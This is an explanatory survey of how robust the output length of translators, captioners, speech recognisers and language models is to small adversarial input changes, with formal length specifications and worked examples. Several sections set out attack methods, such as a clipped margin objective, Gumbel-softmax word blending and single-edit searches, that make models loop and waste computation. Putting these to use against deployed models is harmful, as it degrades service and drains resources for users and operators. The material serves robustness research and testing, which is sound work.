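# Robustness of output length in sequence-generation models to adversarial input changes

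## What decides how long a model's output is?

Sequence-generation models are neural networks that turn an input, such as a sentence, picture, recording or question, into text. They produce the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens isn't fixed in advance. The output length, written ℓ(x) for an input x, is the number of tokens before a special end-of-sequence token (EOS). It is robust if no small change to x can greatly increase or decrease it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) posed this problem for machine translation and image captioning in *Knowing When to Stop*. Later work has studied it in speech recognition, in models that describe and discuss pictures, and in language models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

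### The generation loop

At each step, the model uses the input and the tokens generated so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A small program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical version of this loop, which begins with a start token and runs until the program picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS) or reaches a preset maximum number of steps. Whether the program picks EOS at a given step depends on the input and everything generated so far, but the maximum is fixed regardless of both.

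EOS gets its score in the same way as any other token. In the image captioner that Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built for *Show and Tell*, a stop word closes every training caption, and training raises the probability of that stop word in its place just as it raises the probability of the words before it. No separate part of the network sets a length. (Conventions for counting differ by one: *Chatter Attack* (2026) includes the EOS itself and takes the smaller of that count and the cap.)

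### Choosing the next token

The raw scores are called logits. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

The user sets the temperature T. A low T concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high T spreads it out (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, *Large Language Models*, 2026).

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit and never revises an earlier choice. Full sampling draws at random from the whole distribution. Since softmax gives every token a positive probability, full sampling can stop at any step, and if the chance of stopping were a constant h, EOS would arrive at step 1/h on average. Two common methods shorten the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case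 of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. If EOS is not on the list, the output cannot end at that step, a point Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) develop in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*.

Beam search keeps several candidate outputs. At each step it extends every unfinished candidate by every possible token, sums each candidate's token log-probabilities, and keeps the n candidates with the highest totals. It stops when the top candidate ends in EOS. With n = 1 this is greedy decoding. Translation systems have long used beam search, but according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

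The decoding method can affect output length as much as the model does. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran one English-German translator on 2,169 test sentences. Greedy decoding gave a length ratio of 1.02 and beam search with n = 10 gave 1.00, where 1 means the translations were about the correct length. An exact search for the single most probable output gave a ratio of 0.06, and for 51.8% of the sentences the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because each added token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. If EOS has a probability of 0.01 at the first step, and a good 30-token translation gets 0.8 at each of its steps, the good translation has a total probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001, which is lower than the empty translation's 0.01. Greedy decoding never finds the empty translation because EOS is far from being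 the most probable token at the first step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common correction for beam search, which is to divide the total score by a power of the length.

The output length ℓ(x) depends on both the model and the decoding method. Wang and colleagues define it under greedy decoding, where each input has only one output and therefore one length.

### The kinds of model

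Most translation models are encoder-decoder models. An encoder processes the whole source sentence, and a decoder then uses the encoder's output to write the translation token by token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that decoder-only models have largely replaced this design for general-purpose work, though encoder-decoder models keep some advantages where input and output are clearly separate.

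Image captioners use the same design but take a picture as input. In *Show and Tell*, a convolutional network condenses the picture into a vector. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, receives that vector once and writes the caption from it. Such models are small by present standards.

Speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper encode a recording and decode a transcript. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that Whisper's decoder starts from a few special tokens that set the language and the task, then generates text, typically by greedy decoding, until it produces an end-of-text token. *OWSM-CTC* (2024) presents a recogniser that does not feed its own output back. On speech translation tests, it almost never fell into repetition, while a comparable encoder-decoder model did so many times, even with beam search.

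Decoder-only language models, the kind behind most chat systems, treat the prompt and the reply as one continuous text and keep extending it. Some write out their reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek-AI, describes a training template that puts the reasoning between two markers and the answer after it, so the model has to end both the reasoning and the answer. The company rewarded the first model it trained this way for correct answers in the right format and put no constraint on the reasoning itself, which grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training. When the company raised the length cap in training from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, the average response length jumped.

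### A three-step example

Take an invented translator with a vocabulary of four tokens, running greedily on some input x. These are its logits.

| Step | Text so far | dogs | bark | and | EOS | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | dogs |
| 2 | dogs | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | bark |
| 3 | dogs bark | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | EOS |

The output is "dogs bark", and ℓ(x) = 2. The continuation margin is the highest logit among the ordinary tokens minus the EOS logit, and greedy decoding continues while it is positive. Here it is 6.0 at the first step, 2.5 at the second and −0.2 at the third.

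Suppose a slight change to the input lowers the EOS logit at step 3 from 2.6 to 2.3 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged, although a real change would disturb every logit at least a little. The margin becomes +0.1, so greedy decoding now picks "and" as the third token instead of ending the output. The probability of EOS falls only from about 50% to about 42% under softmax with T = 1, so full sampling would still end the output there quite often. A shift of only 0.1 would not have changed the greedy output.

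The loop now continues from "dogs bark and", which the original run never produced. Suppose the logits after it favour "bark", at 3.0 against −0.5 for EOS, and the logits after "dogs bark and bark" favour "and", at 2.9 against 2.2 for EOS. If the pattern holds, the output runs to the cap. The input change doesn't need to alter any of these later logits. They could be the same for the original input, where they have no effect because greedy decoding stops before reaching them. After one missed stop, the output's length depends on how the model continues text it would not otherwise have had to continue.

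The model often repeats itself there. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, each repeated copy of a phrase raised the probability of another.

Something close to the example happens without an attacker. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran language models with greedy decoding on identical prompts, varying only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, for 12 combinations in all. These settings can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after each addition, the logits change slightly. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another, and the two answers differed from that point on. In a common 16-bit number format, the length of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answer to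 a given competition mathematics problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the 12 set-ups. For a non-reasoning model of similar size, the figure was 211. Part of this gap is due to the output caps, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning model and 2,048 for the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero.

Greedy decoding gives one fixed output only if the hardware and arithmetic are also fixed. If the model picks a different ordinary word at an early step, the output can end thousands of tokens earlier or later, even if the end-of-sequence (EOS) token was not close to being chosen at that step.

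### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is an input change chosen to make a model fail, normally under a rule that keeps the change small. The perturbation set, S, contains every changed input the rule allows. For pictures and sound, the rule is usually a bound on a norm, which measures the size of the difference between the original and changed inputs. The most common choice here is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel or sound sample. Wang and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and allow every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than δ. Raina and colleagues add 0.64 seconds of new sound before a recording and limit the amplitude of the added sound to 0.02, leaving the speech itself unchanged.

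Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the limit on an attacker is a number of edits. Wang and colleagues let the attacker replace a fraction δ of the tokens, rounded up. At δ = 0.2, the attacker can replace two tokens in a ten-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this allows about 46 billion different sentences, too many to try one by one.

How an attacker searches such a set depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Feng and colleagues built a version of their method for each case.

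White-box access makes gradients available. Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights accordingly. An attacker holds the weights still and computes instead how some loss L, a number that is high when the model fails, changes with each part of the input. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, appears in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as a repeated update:

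x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Each round moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises L, and Π then returns the image to the perturbation set if it has left it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, δ is 0.10, α is 0.04, and raising the pixel's value keeps raising L. The pixel goes to 0.54, then 0.58, and then 0.60, because 0.62 is out of bounds. A strong attack may need thousands of these rounds, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). For text, the gradient gives only a direction between tokens, and the attacker still has to find real tokens in that direction.

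The search can fail even when a harmful input exists, so an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety. Length is also hard to optimize directly because it changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient. In the example above, ℓ(x) stayed at 2 until the EOS logit had fallen by 0.2, then jumped. Attackers have to optimize a smoother quantity instead.

### What a wrong length costs

Each output token requires another run of the decoder, so computing time and energy grow with the length of the output. Feng and colleagues report that inserting the letter "b" into one word of the input to a public German-English translator hosted on Hugging Face raised its response time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. On a shared service, the extra computation can also delay other users, and on a phone it drains the battery.

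The other problem is that the program that uses the text next may expect a certain length, as in television captioning. *CAST* (2026) describes a deployed system whose makers added a detector for transcripts that loop. In a run on 100 programmes and other items, all ordinary broadcasts, the detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments.

Runaway text can also distort a measured error rate. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of recognisers for impaired speech, first recorded a character error rate of 103.57% for a small Whisper model. A rate above 100% is possible because every surplus character counts as an error, and greedy decoding could produce up to 200 tokens for clips that averaged 2.4 seconds. A block on repeated phrases, a five-way beam search and a cap scaled to the length of each clip together lowered the rate by 26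 percentage points, but their separate effects are unknown. A low fixed cap would not have worked as well because it would have cut real words from the transcripts of the longest clips, which ran past 18 seconds.

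## What does it mean for output length to be robust?

To call a model's output length robust, one has to fix which changed inputs count and which lengths are acceptable. Wang and colleagues do this with a single condition. Let x be the original input, S its perturbation set and K a whole number. The model meets the length specification if

ℓ(x′) ≤ K for every x′ in S.

Formally, ℓ(x′) is the first step, counting from 0, at which greedy decoding outputs EOS. If decoding never outputs EOS, ℓ(x′) is undefined. If we treat it as infinite, such an input violates the specification for every K.

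The condition concerns the worst case, so a single allowed input with an output longer than K is a counterexample, however rare such inputs are. Equivalently, a counterexample is an allowed input whose continuation margin stays positive through the first K + 1 steps. The changed input that made the invented translator continue after "dogs bark" is a counterexample for K = 2.

Raising K or removing inputs from S makes the specification easier to meet, so a certificate for a set also holds for every subset. A counterexample for the full set may not apply to a subset, because the subset may not contain that input.

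### Which changed inputs count

For images, δ limits the change to any single pixel, and Wang and colleagues try values from 0.001 to 0.5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the 256 grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.008 apart. A δ of 0.001 is about an eighth of one grey level, while 0.5 is about 64 levels and plainly visible.

The attacker can replace at most ⌈δn⌉ tokens (δn rounded up) in a sentence of n tokens, so any δ above zero allows at least one replacement. In a three-token sentence, the attacker can change a third of the text even when δ = 0.1.

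The sets grow quickly with δ. The German-English translator in the same experiments has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens. In a ten-token sentence at δ = 0.3, the attacker can choose three positions in 120 ways and put any of 36,547 new tokens in each. Replacing exactly three tokens therefore allows

120 × 36,547³ ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁵ inputs.

At a million inputs per second, trying them all would take about 186 years, so a proof has to treat many inputs at once.

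Replacing tokens keeps the sentence at n tokens, which leaves out attackers who add or remove words. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which certifies classifiers of sequences such as program files, instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. S then contains every sequence within r edits of x. Deleting the first of ten tokens and adding a new one at the end takes only two edits but can change the token at all ten positions, which a limit of three replacements would not allow. With r = 3, S contains every sequence that three replacements can produce, and many more.

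The unit used to count edits also matters. Huang and colleagues can count edits in single bytes or in whole machine instructions. In text, replacing one letter changes only one character, but it can change several tokens if the model's tokenizer then splits the word differently.

*Chatter Attack* adds a prefix to a language model's prompt. Its stated objective is to choose the prefix that maximises output length, with no limit on the prefix's size. A limit on edit distance would also limit the prefix, because a prefix of m tokens is m insertions. An addition can also be measured relative to the input. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades padding by the ratio of the changed prompt's length to the original's. Ten added tokens double a ten-token sentence but lengthen a 5,000-token document by only 0.2%.

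An insertion's share of the input isn't enough to determine whether it is small, because a few added words can be an instruction. If "Repeat this a thousand times" is added to a long document, a long output is the right response. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* accordingly grades conflicting instructions by how explicit they are. By contrast, the faint sound that Raina and colleagues put before a recording contains no words, so the correct transcript stays the same. For judging output length, an insertion is no longer small once it makes up a large share of the input or changes what the model should produce.

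### Other requirements on length

A maximum length catches only outputs that run on. Other requirements use the same set S:

| Requirement | Condition for every x′ in S | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ℓ(x′) ≤ K | More than K tokens before EOS |
| Minimum | ℓ(x′) ≥ m | EOS before m tokens |
| Band | m ≤ ℓ(x′) ≤ K | Too many tokens or too few |
| Limited change | ℓ(x′) is within d of ℓ(x) | An output over d tokens longer or shorter than the original one |
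| Bounded risk | Pr[ℓ(x′) > K] ≤ p under sampling | An input whose probability of a longer output is above p |
| Eventual termination | ℓ(x′) is finite | An output that never ends |

The band sets both a maximum and a minimum output length, because an empty output satisfies any maximum and an endless one satisfies any minimum.

For one original input, a limit on the change in length is equivalent to a fixed band. If ℓ(x) = 20 and d = 5, every changed input must produce between 15 and 25 tokens. A single band is not enough when the requirement covers many original inputs, because a 5-token translation and a 500-token one need separate bands. Finding a violation requires comparing the output lengths for the original and changed inputs. The requirement also treats the original length as correct. If the model already loops for 2,000 tokens on x, a changed input that prevents the loop violates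 the requirement.

Under full sampling, ℓ(x′) is random and always has some chance of exceeding K, so p must be above zero. A single long sample doesn't show that the model fails the requirement, since it may be one of the rare long samples allowed under the requirement.

A bound on output length under greedy decoding does not imply one under sampling, or vice versa. Suppose that at every step EOS has probability 0.3 and the best ordinary token has 0.4. Greedy decoding then never stops, but sampling exceeds 50 tokens with probability 0.7⁵¹, or about 1 in 80 million. If instead EOS has probability 0.2 at the first step and no ordinary token has more than 0.1, greedy decoding stops at once, while sampling continues with probability 0.8 and may then go on for a long time.

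Requiring the condition to hold for every x′ in S is much stricter than requiring it to hold on average, because a single disastrous input among 5.9 × 10¹⁵ would barely change the average.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) calculates such probabilities for one input at a time. Its program builds a tree of possible outputs, cuts it off at a depth of 20, and adds up the probability of the branches that are unfinished at that depth. For a model that writes chemical formulas as text, this total averaged 0.018 over 200 prompts. The true probability could be higher, because the program drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and very unlikely branches, some of which might also have been unfinished at the cut-off. The 200 prompts are separate starting points, so the average does not bound the probability for a prompt that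 an attacker has altered.

Spieker and colleagues write their requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements such as "the probability of ever reaching this state is at most p". Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb had already used PCTL on models such as Llama and Gemma in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), considering only the most probable tokens at each step.

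A guarantee of eventual termination is weaker than a guarantee of termination within a fixed maximum. *From Liveness to Promptness*, a paper by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi on verifying systems that run indefinitely, describes an intermediate guarantee, in which one bound covers every run but is not known in advance. The paper also gives an example with no such bound. A system can stay in its first state for any number of steps, then passes through a second state and remains in a third forever. A signal is on in the first and third states and off in the second. In every run the signal eventually stays on permanently, but the wait can be arbitrarily long.

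If the number of text edits is limited, S is finite. So if all 5.9 × 10¹⁵ inputs give finite outputs, the longest output bounds the length of all the others, even if nobody can find it. A set of pictures is infinite in exact arithmetic, so every output could be finite even though no single bound covers them all. On an actual computer, pixel values have limited precision, so the set is finite again.

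### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements on a running program into safety properties, which forbid something bad, and liveness properties, which demand that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction a precise form. They treat a property P as a set of acceptable runs:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
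- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

A fixed maximum is a safety property. With K = 100, the 101st ordinary token settles the matter, whatever follows. A minimum is also a safety property, since an EOS that comes too early is equally beyond repair. Termination is one of Alpern and Schneider's own examples of liveness. After a million tokens without EOS, the next token could still be EOS, so nobody can refute termination just by watching the output. (Someone who knows the weights might still prove that a particular loop never ends.)

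Some requirements combine a liveness property with a safety property, such as "the output ends and has at least m tokens." Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a liveness property and a safety property.

The distinction affects how one checks a model. A test can refute a fixed maximum length K in K + 1 steps. To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that rules out the bad event and shows that it holds at every step. Proving liveness typically involves finding a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever. When the model samples its output, the corresponding question is whether it stops with probability 1.

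For someone waiting for a translation, a fixed bound is also more useful than a guarantee that the translation will eventually finish. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety, while an eventual response is a classic liveness property. According to Kupferman and colleagues, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound".

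### When is a length wrong?

Changing a word in the input can rightly change the output's length. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, argue that an altered input exposes a weakness only if the correct output should have stayed the same. If an attacker turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", the translation ought to change. Text has no standard measure of distance like the norms used for images, so they judge attacks by meaning, and a good attack preserves the source's meaning while destroying the translation's.

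They tested this by replacing three words in each French, German or Czech sentence and comparing the result with the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap of short character sequences. The average score was between 69 and 74, depending on the language and model, when any replacement word was allowed, and between 83 and 88 when only misspellings of the original word were allowed. Of the French pairs that human raters considered essentially equal in meaning, 90% scored above 78. Misspellings keep most of the letters, which raises their score, and chrF's correlation with the French ratings was only 0.586, so the size of the difference in meaning is uncertain. But some of the unrestricted replacements clearly ruined the sentence, such as one that turned the French for "Why do this?" into roughly "building do this?".

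Wang and colleagues don't require altered inputs to keep their meaning. One of their altered German sentences is a string of unrelated words and fragments, so it has no correct translation and therefore no correct output length. The translator's output repeats "names" over and over, which is wrong however the input is read. A fluent translation of 25 tokens where the original had 12 would be much harder to judge. The objection is also stronger against attacks than against proofs, because a proof that covers all replacements includes those that preserve meaning, while an attack may depend on a replacement that doesn't.

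Often there is no correct output length. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by using pictures of one to three handwritten digits. The correct caption lists the digits, so K can be the true number of digits in each picture. For photographs they use 20 words, the limit on captions in the training data. For translation, where a good translator could render the same sentence in 18 tokens or 25, they report the distribution of lengths. An output can also have exactly the reference length and still be wrong, as when a caption misreads a 7 as a 1.

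With chat and reasoning models, a long answer may be a good one. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks that waste computation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of excess. In "overthinking", the text is still relevant to the task but longer than is useful. In "unbounded drift", the model strays from the task or no longer stops normally, often because it falls into a loop. They say that length alone does not distinguish the two. An 8,000-token answer could be either, or a proof that needs that many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also find no standard way of evaluating these attacks, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

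At δ = 1 the attacker can replace the whole sentence. S then contains every sequence of n tokens, about 4 × 10⁴⁵ of them for n = 10, and only the original's length matters. The specification is no longer about small changes, but it still means that no input of n tokens gives more than K tokens of output. A company that runs a public translator would want to know this, because its users can submit anything and a long output costs as much for nonsense as for a real sentence. Whether a replacement preserves meaning doesn't matter for that purpose, though it does if the specification is meant to detect bad translations.

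Wang and colleagues respond to doubts about realism by arguing that norm-bounded changes to pictures became the standard test for image classifiers, despite similar doubts, because they capture the essential difficulty of making a classifier robust. They believe stable output length can do the same for models with variable-length outputs, where an attacker's objective has no useful gradient. This is a good reason to study length, but it doesn't make every long output an error. The comparison also works better for pictures than for text. Changing each pixel by 0.01 will hardly ever alter what a photograph shows, so the old caption remains correct, whereas replacing one token can turn a request for a summary into a request for the full text.

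## How can an attack lengthen an output when length has no gradient?

Output length changes only in whole numbers, so an attacker can't use its gradient to guide a search. An attacker who edits text also can't make arbitrarily small changes to the input. Earlier attacks on captioners and translators tried to make the model produce a particular sentence or keyword, so the attacker could raise the probability of that text directly. An attacker who only wants length has no such target, because they don't know in advance which words the long output will contain. Wang and colleagues note that the long output also has to be unlike the outputs in the training data.

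### A substitute for length

Wang and colleagues replace length with a quantity built from the continuation margins. Suppose greedy decoding on the current input takes k steps, the last of which outputs EOS. Write oₜ[z] for the logit of token z at step t. The attacker minimises

J(x) = Σₜ max( oₜ[EOS] − max oₜ[z], −ε )

The sum runs over steps 1 to k, the inner maximum covers every token z except EOS, and ε is a small positive number. Ignoring ε, each term is the continuation margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive where greedy decoding stops and negative where it continues. If the attacker makes every term negative, the output continues past step k, and the attacker can repeat the process with a larger k.

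The −ε clips the terms from below. The invented translator that produced "dogs bark" had margins of 6.0, 2.5 and −0.2. With ε = 1, this gives:

| Step | EOS logit minus best other logit | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | −8.3 | −1.8 |

One change to the input lowers the EOS logit at step 3 by 0.3, which makes the output continue. Another raises the logit of "dogs" at step 1 by 1.0, which doesn't affect the length because decoding was not close to stopping there. Without clipping, the change at step 1 looks better because it lowers the sum to −9.3, while the change at step 3 lowers it only to −8.6. With clipping, the change at step 1 leaves the sum at −1.8, and the change at step 3 lowers it to −2.1. A term that has reached −ε has a gradient of zero, so the search works only on the steps where EOS is still chosen or close to being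 chosen.

With clipping, a low enough sum also guarantees that the output has passed step k. No term can be lower than −ε, so the sum can fall below −(k − 1)ε only if every term is negative. In the example, the threshold is −2 and the sum is −2.1. The unclipped sum gives no such guarantee, since it was already −8.3 when the output still ended at step 3.

In the next round the attacker includes two more steps. These had margins of 3.5 and 0.7 in the earlier example, so the five terms are now −1, −1, −0.1, −1 and −0.7. Only the third and fifth have a gradient.

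J also has jumps. When the model switches to a different word at some step, all the later logits change abruptly, because the decoder uses the new word to compute them. Between switches, the logits vary smoothly with the input, so gradient descent can make progress there.

### Blending words

For a picture, the attacker can now run projected gradient descent on J. For a sentence, Wang and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a standard technique for choices among separate items. It works because a network computes with a word's embedding, which is a list of numbers, so the network can also take a blend of 60% of one embedding and 40% of another as input. No sentence corresponds to this blend, but the attacker can change its proportions by arbitrarily small amounts.

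For each position they may change, the attacker keeps a vector π with one number per vocabulary token. It starts at 1 for the token now in that position and −1 for all the others. Softmax turns π into probabilities p. The attacker then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each token, computes the noise g = −log(−log u), and forms the blend

x̃ = softmax( (g + log p) / τ )

Choosing the token with the highest g + log p is equivalent to drawing a token at random with probabilities p. The formula gives a softened version of that choice, and the temperature τ controls how soft it is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their noise values g are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At τ = 1, the formula blends the tokens with weights of about 44%, 51% and 4%. At τ = 0.1, the weights are about 19%, 81% and almost 0%, which is much closer to choosing a single token.

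The blend depends smoothly on π, so the attacker can follow the gradient of J to adjust π repeatedly, then draw real tokens from the final probabilities. Because the search improves blends, a sentence made of real tokens may do much worse than the blend. The search also starts far from the original sentence. The starting values make the original token the most probable one, but with this translator's vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, its probability is only about 0.02%.

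### The translation experiment

Wang and colleagues attacked a public German-English translator, a recurrent network whose decoder can refer back to individual source words. They drew 100 sentences from a development set. The longest had 78 tokens, and none of the ordinary translations exceeded 75 tokens. In each sentence of n tokens, the attack picked ⌈δn⌉ positions at random. Random search filled those positions with random tokens 10,000 times per sentence, producing a million translations at each δ. Gradient search instead ran 800 optimisation steps.

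Of each million random translations, 79 were longer than 100 tokens at δ = 0.3, 11 at δ = 0.5 and 3 at δ = 1. The longest had 312 tokens, while the original sequence had six. Partly intact sentences seem to produce long outputs more often than strings of random tokens do. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the falling numbers to the smaller search space at low δ, but the share of long outputs in a random sample depends only on how common they are in the search space, not on its size.

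Gradient search had little success at the lower values of δ. At δ = 1, about 10% of the attacks produced more than 100 tokens, and one three-token input produced 575. Wang and colleagues describe the 10% rate as 1,000 times that of random search, but random search succeeded 3 times in a million tries, which makes the ratio more than 30,000. Both figures overstate the advantage of gradient search because they compare a whole search with a single random try. Random search had 10,000 tries per sentence, and its three successes at δ = 1 came from at most three of the 100 sentences. Measured per sentence, gradient search succeeded at least about three times as often. The published counts don't show whether it had any advantage at δ = 0.3.

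Wang and colleagues looked for the bottleneck by letting the attacker replace the embeddings at the chosen positions with any vectors, including ones that match no real word. Every attack then produced more than 500 tokens. So the substitute objective works well on this translator, and the difficulty is in converting the vectors back to words. An attacker can't avoid that difficulty on a public translator, because it accepts only text.

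### Repetition loops

The long translations often end by repeating one word or a few words many times, so the attacker doesn't have to suppress EOS separately at 500 steps, which would be very hard. In all three examples that Wang and colleagues print, the repeated word comes from the altered input, either directly or in translation. In one, a three-token input leads to the same brand name hundreds of times. They also describe an English-German translator whose output could end in a long row of question marks, and suggest that its decoder was stuck in one state.

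A recurrent decoder computes its next state from its current state, the last token and the source sentence. Suppose it has just produced "names" and feeding "names" back in returns it to the same state. The logits are then the same, so it produces "names" again, and a positive continuation margin stays positive indefinitely. If the state only comes close to repeating, the margin can drift until EOS has the highest logit. That seems to have happened in the printed examples, which end in EOS after long repetitions. Because of such loops, a search that considers only the first k steps can produce an output many times longer than k.

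### The captioner that barely gave way

The same method almost completely failed on *Show and Tell*. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 images with plainly visible perturbations (δ = 0.5), and only one produced a caption longer than 20 words, the maximum in the training data. That caption had 25 words.

They give two reasons: the model is strongly biased towards the kind of caption it was trained on, and the gates in its decoder saturate. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its memory the network keeps or replaces at each step. The sigmoid function that computes it has a slope of 0.25 at an input of 0, but only about 0.00005 at an input of 10, so a gradient that passes through saturated gates shrinks to almost nothing.

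A strong bias towards short captions would make the model's captions hard to lengthen by any method, whereas saturated gates would only hinder the gradient search, and pictures with very long captions might still exist. Because a failed attack can't prove that no such pictures exist, Wang and colleagues also developed a method of proof, though they applied it to a much smaller model that captions images of handwritten digits.

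Later results suggest that captioners of this general design are not robust. In *NICGSlowDown*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked four models with convolutional encoders and recurrent decoders. The average maximum norm of their changes was at most 0.04 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 on the scale that Wang and colleagues use. The number of decoder steps rose by 115% to 380%, depending on the model. When they measured the change by the Euclidean norm instead (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), the rise was 409% to 484%. Random noise about eight times as large by that norm raised the number of steps by at most 8%.

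The cap was 60 steps, and most of the Euclidean attacks probably reached it. For one model, caption length increased by 483.86% under each of three attack settings, as it would if every caption ran to the cap. The captions also became useless as descriptions. BLEU, a score for overlap with reference captions, fell by at least 91% in these attacks.

Two of the four decoders were LSTMs, the gated kind of recurrent network that *Show and Tell* uses, and their outputs were about as easy to lengthen as those of the two simpler decoders, or easier. Gates alone therefore do not prevent the attack. However, the decoders also had an attention mechanism, which uses the picture again at every step, while *Show and Tell* receives it only once. The models were also trained on captions of up to 53 words, so their bias towards short captions may have been weaker.

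Chen, Song and colleagues also used a different loss. They point out that lowering the probability of EOS may leave all the earlier words unchanged, so the final step follows the same word as before and EOS is hard to displace. Their loss therefore also lowers the logits of the words that the model currently chooses. The experiments do not separate the effect of this loss from the effects of the different models.

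### Editing one word at a time

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, avoid blended words altogether. Their program makes one real edit at a time and uses gradients only to decide which edits to try. If the model's current output is o₁, …, oₙ, the program tries to lower

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ) )

This is the average, over all steps, of the probability of EOS plus the probability of the token that the model chose. The second term is meant to change the current output words, as in the attack on captioners, and it can easily outweigh the first. At the first step of the invented translator, "dogs" contributes 0.92 and EOS only 0.002.

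The program computes the gradient of f with respect to the embedding of each input token, adds up the components for each token, and picks the token with the greatest influence. It then prepares edits of three kinds:

- Character edits insert one letter or digit into the word. The program tries every character in every place, so with 62 characters an eight-letter word has 9 × 62 = 558 variants.
- Token edits replace the token with another from the vocabulary. The program estimates the effect on f by multiplying the difference between the two embeddings by the gradient, component by component, and adding the products. If the difference is (0.4, −0.4) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), f should change by about −0.16.
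- Structure edits use BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, to find a replacement that preserves the grammatical structure of the sentence.

Finally, the program runs the model on the candidates and keeps the one with the longest output. It repeats the whole procedure for a second or third edit.

Feng and colleagues extended this method in *LLMEffiChecker* to attackers who cannot see the weights. The black-box version has no gradient, so it deletes input tokens one at a time and edits the one whose deletion affects the output most. Depending on the kind of edit, finding a single edit took an average of 16 to 19 seconds with access to the weights and 10 to 22 seconds without it.

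The tests covered six translators, two models that complete sentences and one that writes code. Each model had 1,000 seed inputs, except the code model, CodeGen, whose dataset contains only 427 problems. The table shows the average increase in output length after a single edit, where 100% means the length doubled.

| Model | Cap | Length, one character | Length, one token | Length, one token (black-box) | Delay on a graphics processor, one token |
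|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 512 | 564% | 2,698% | 2,557% | 1,954% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 54% | 232% | 223% | 224% |
| U-DL | 200 | 258% | 604% | 503% | 596% |
| T5 | 200 | 169% | 307% | 319% | 305% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 35% | 25% | 71% | 31% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 23% | 34% | 42% | 29% |
| Flan-T5 | 300 | 328% | 1,210% | 1,242% | 1,228% |
| LaMini-GPT | 200 | 323% | 369% | 242% | 2,107% |
| CodeGen | 200 | 110% | 182% | 118% | 640% |

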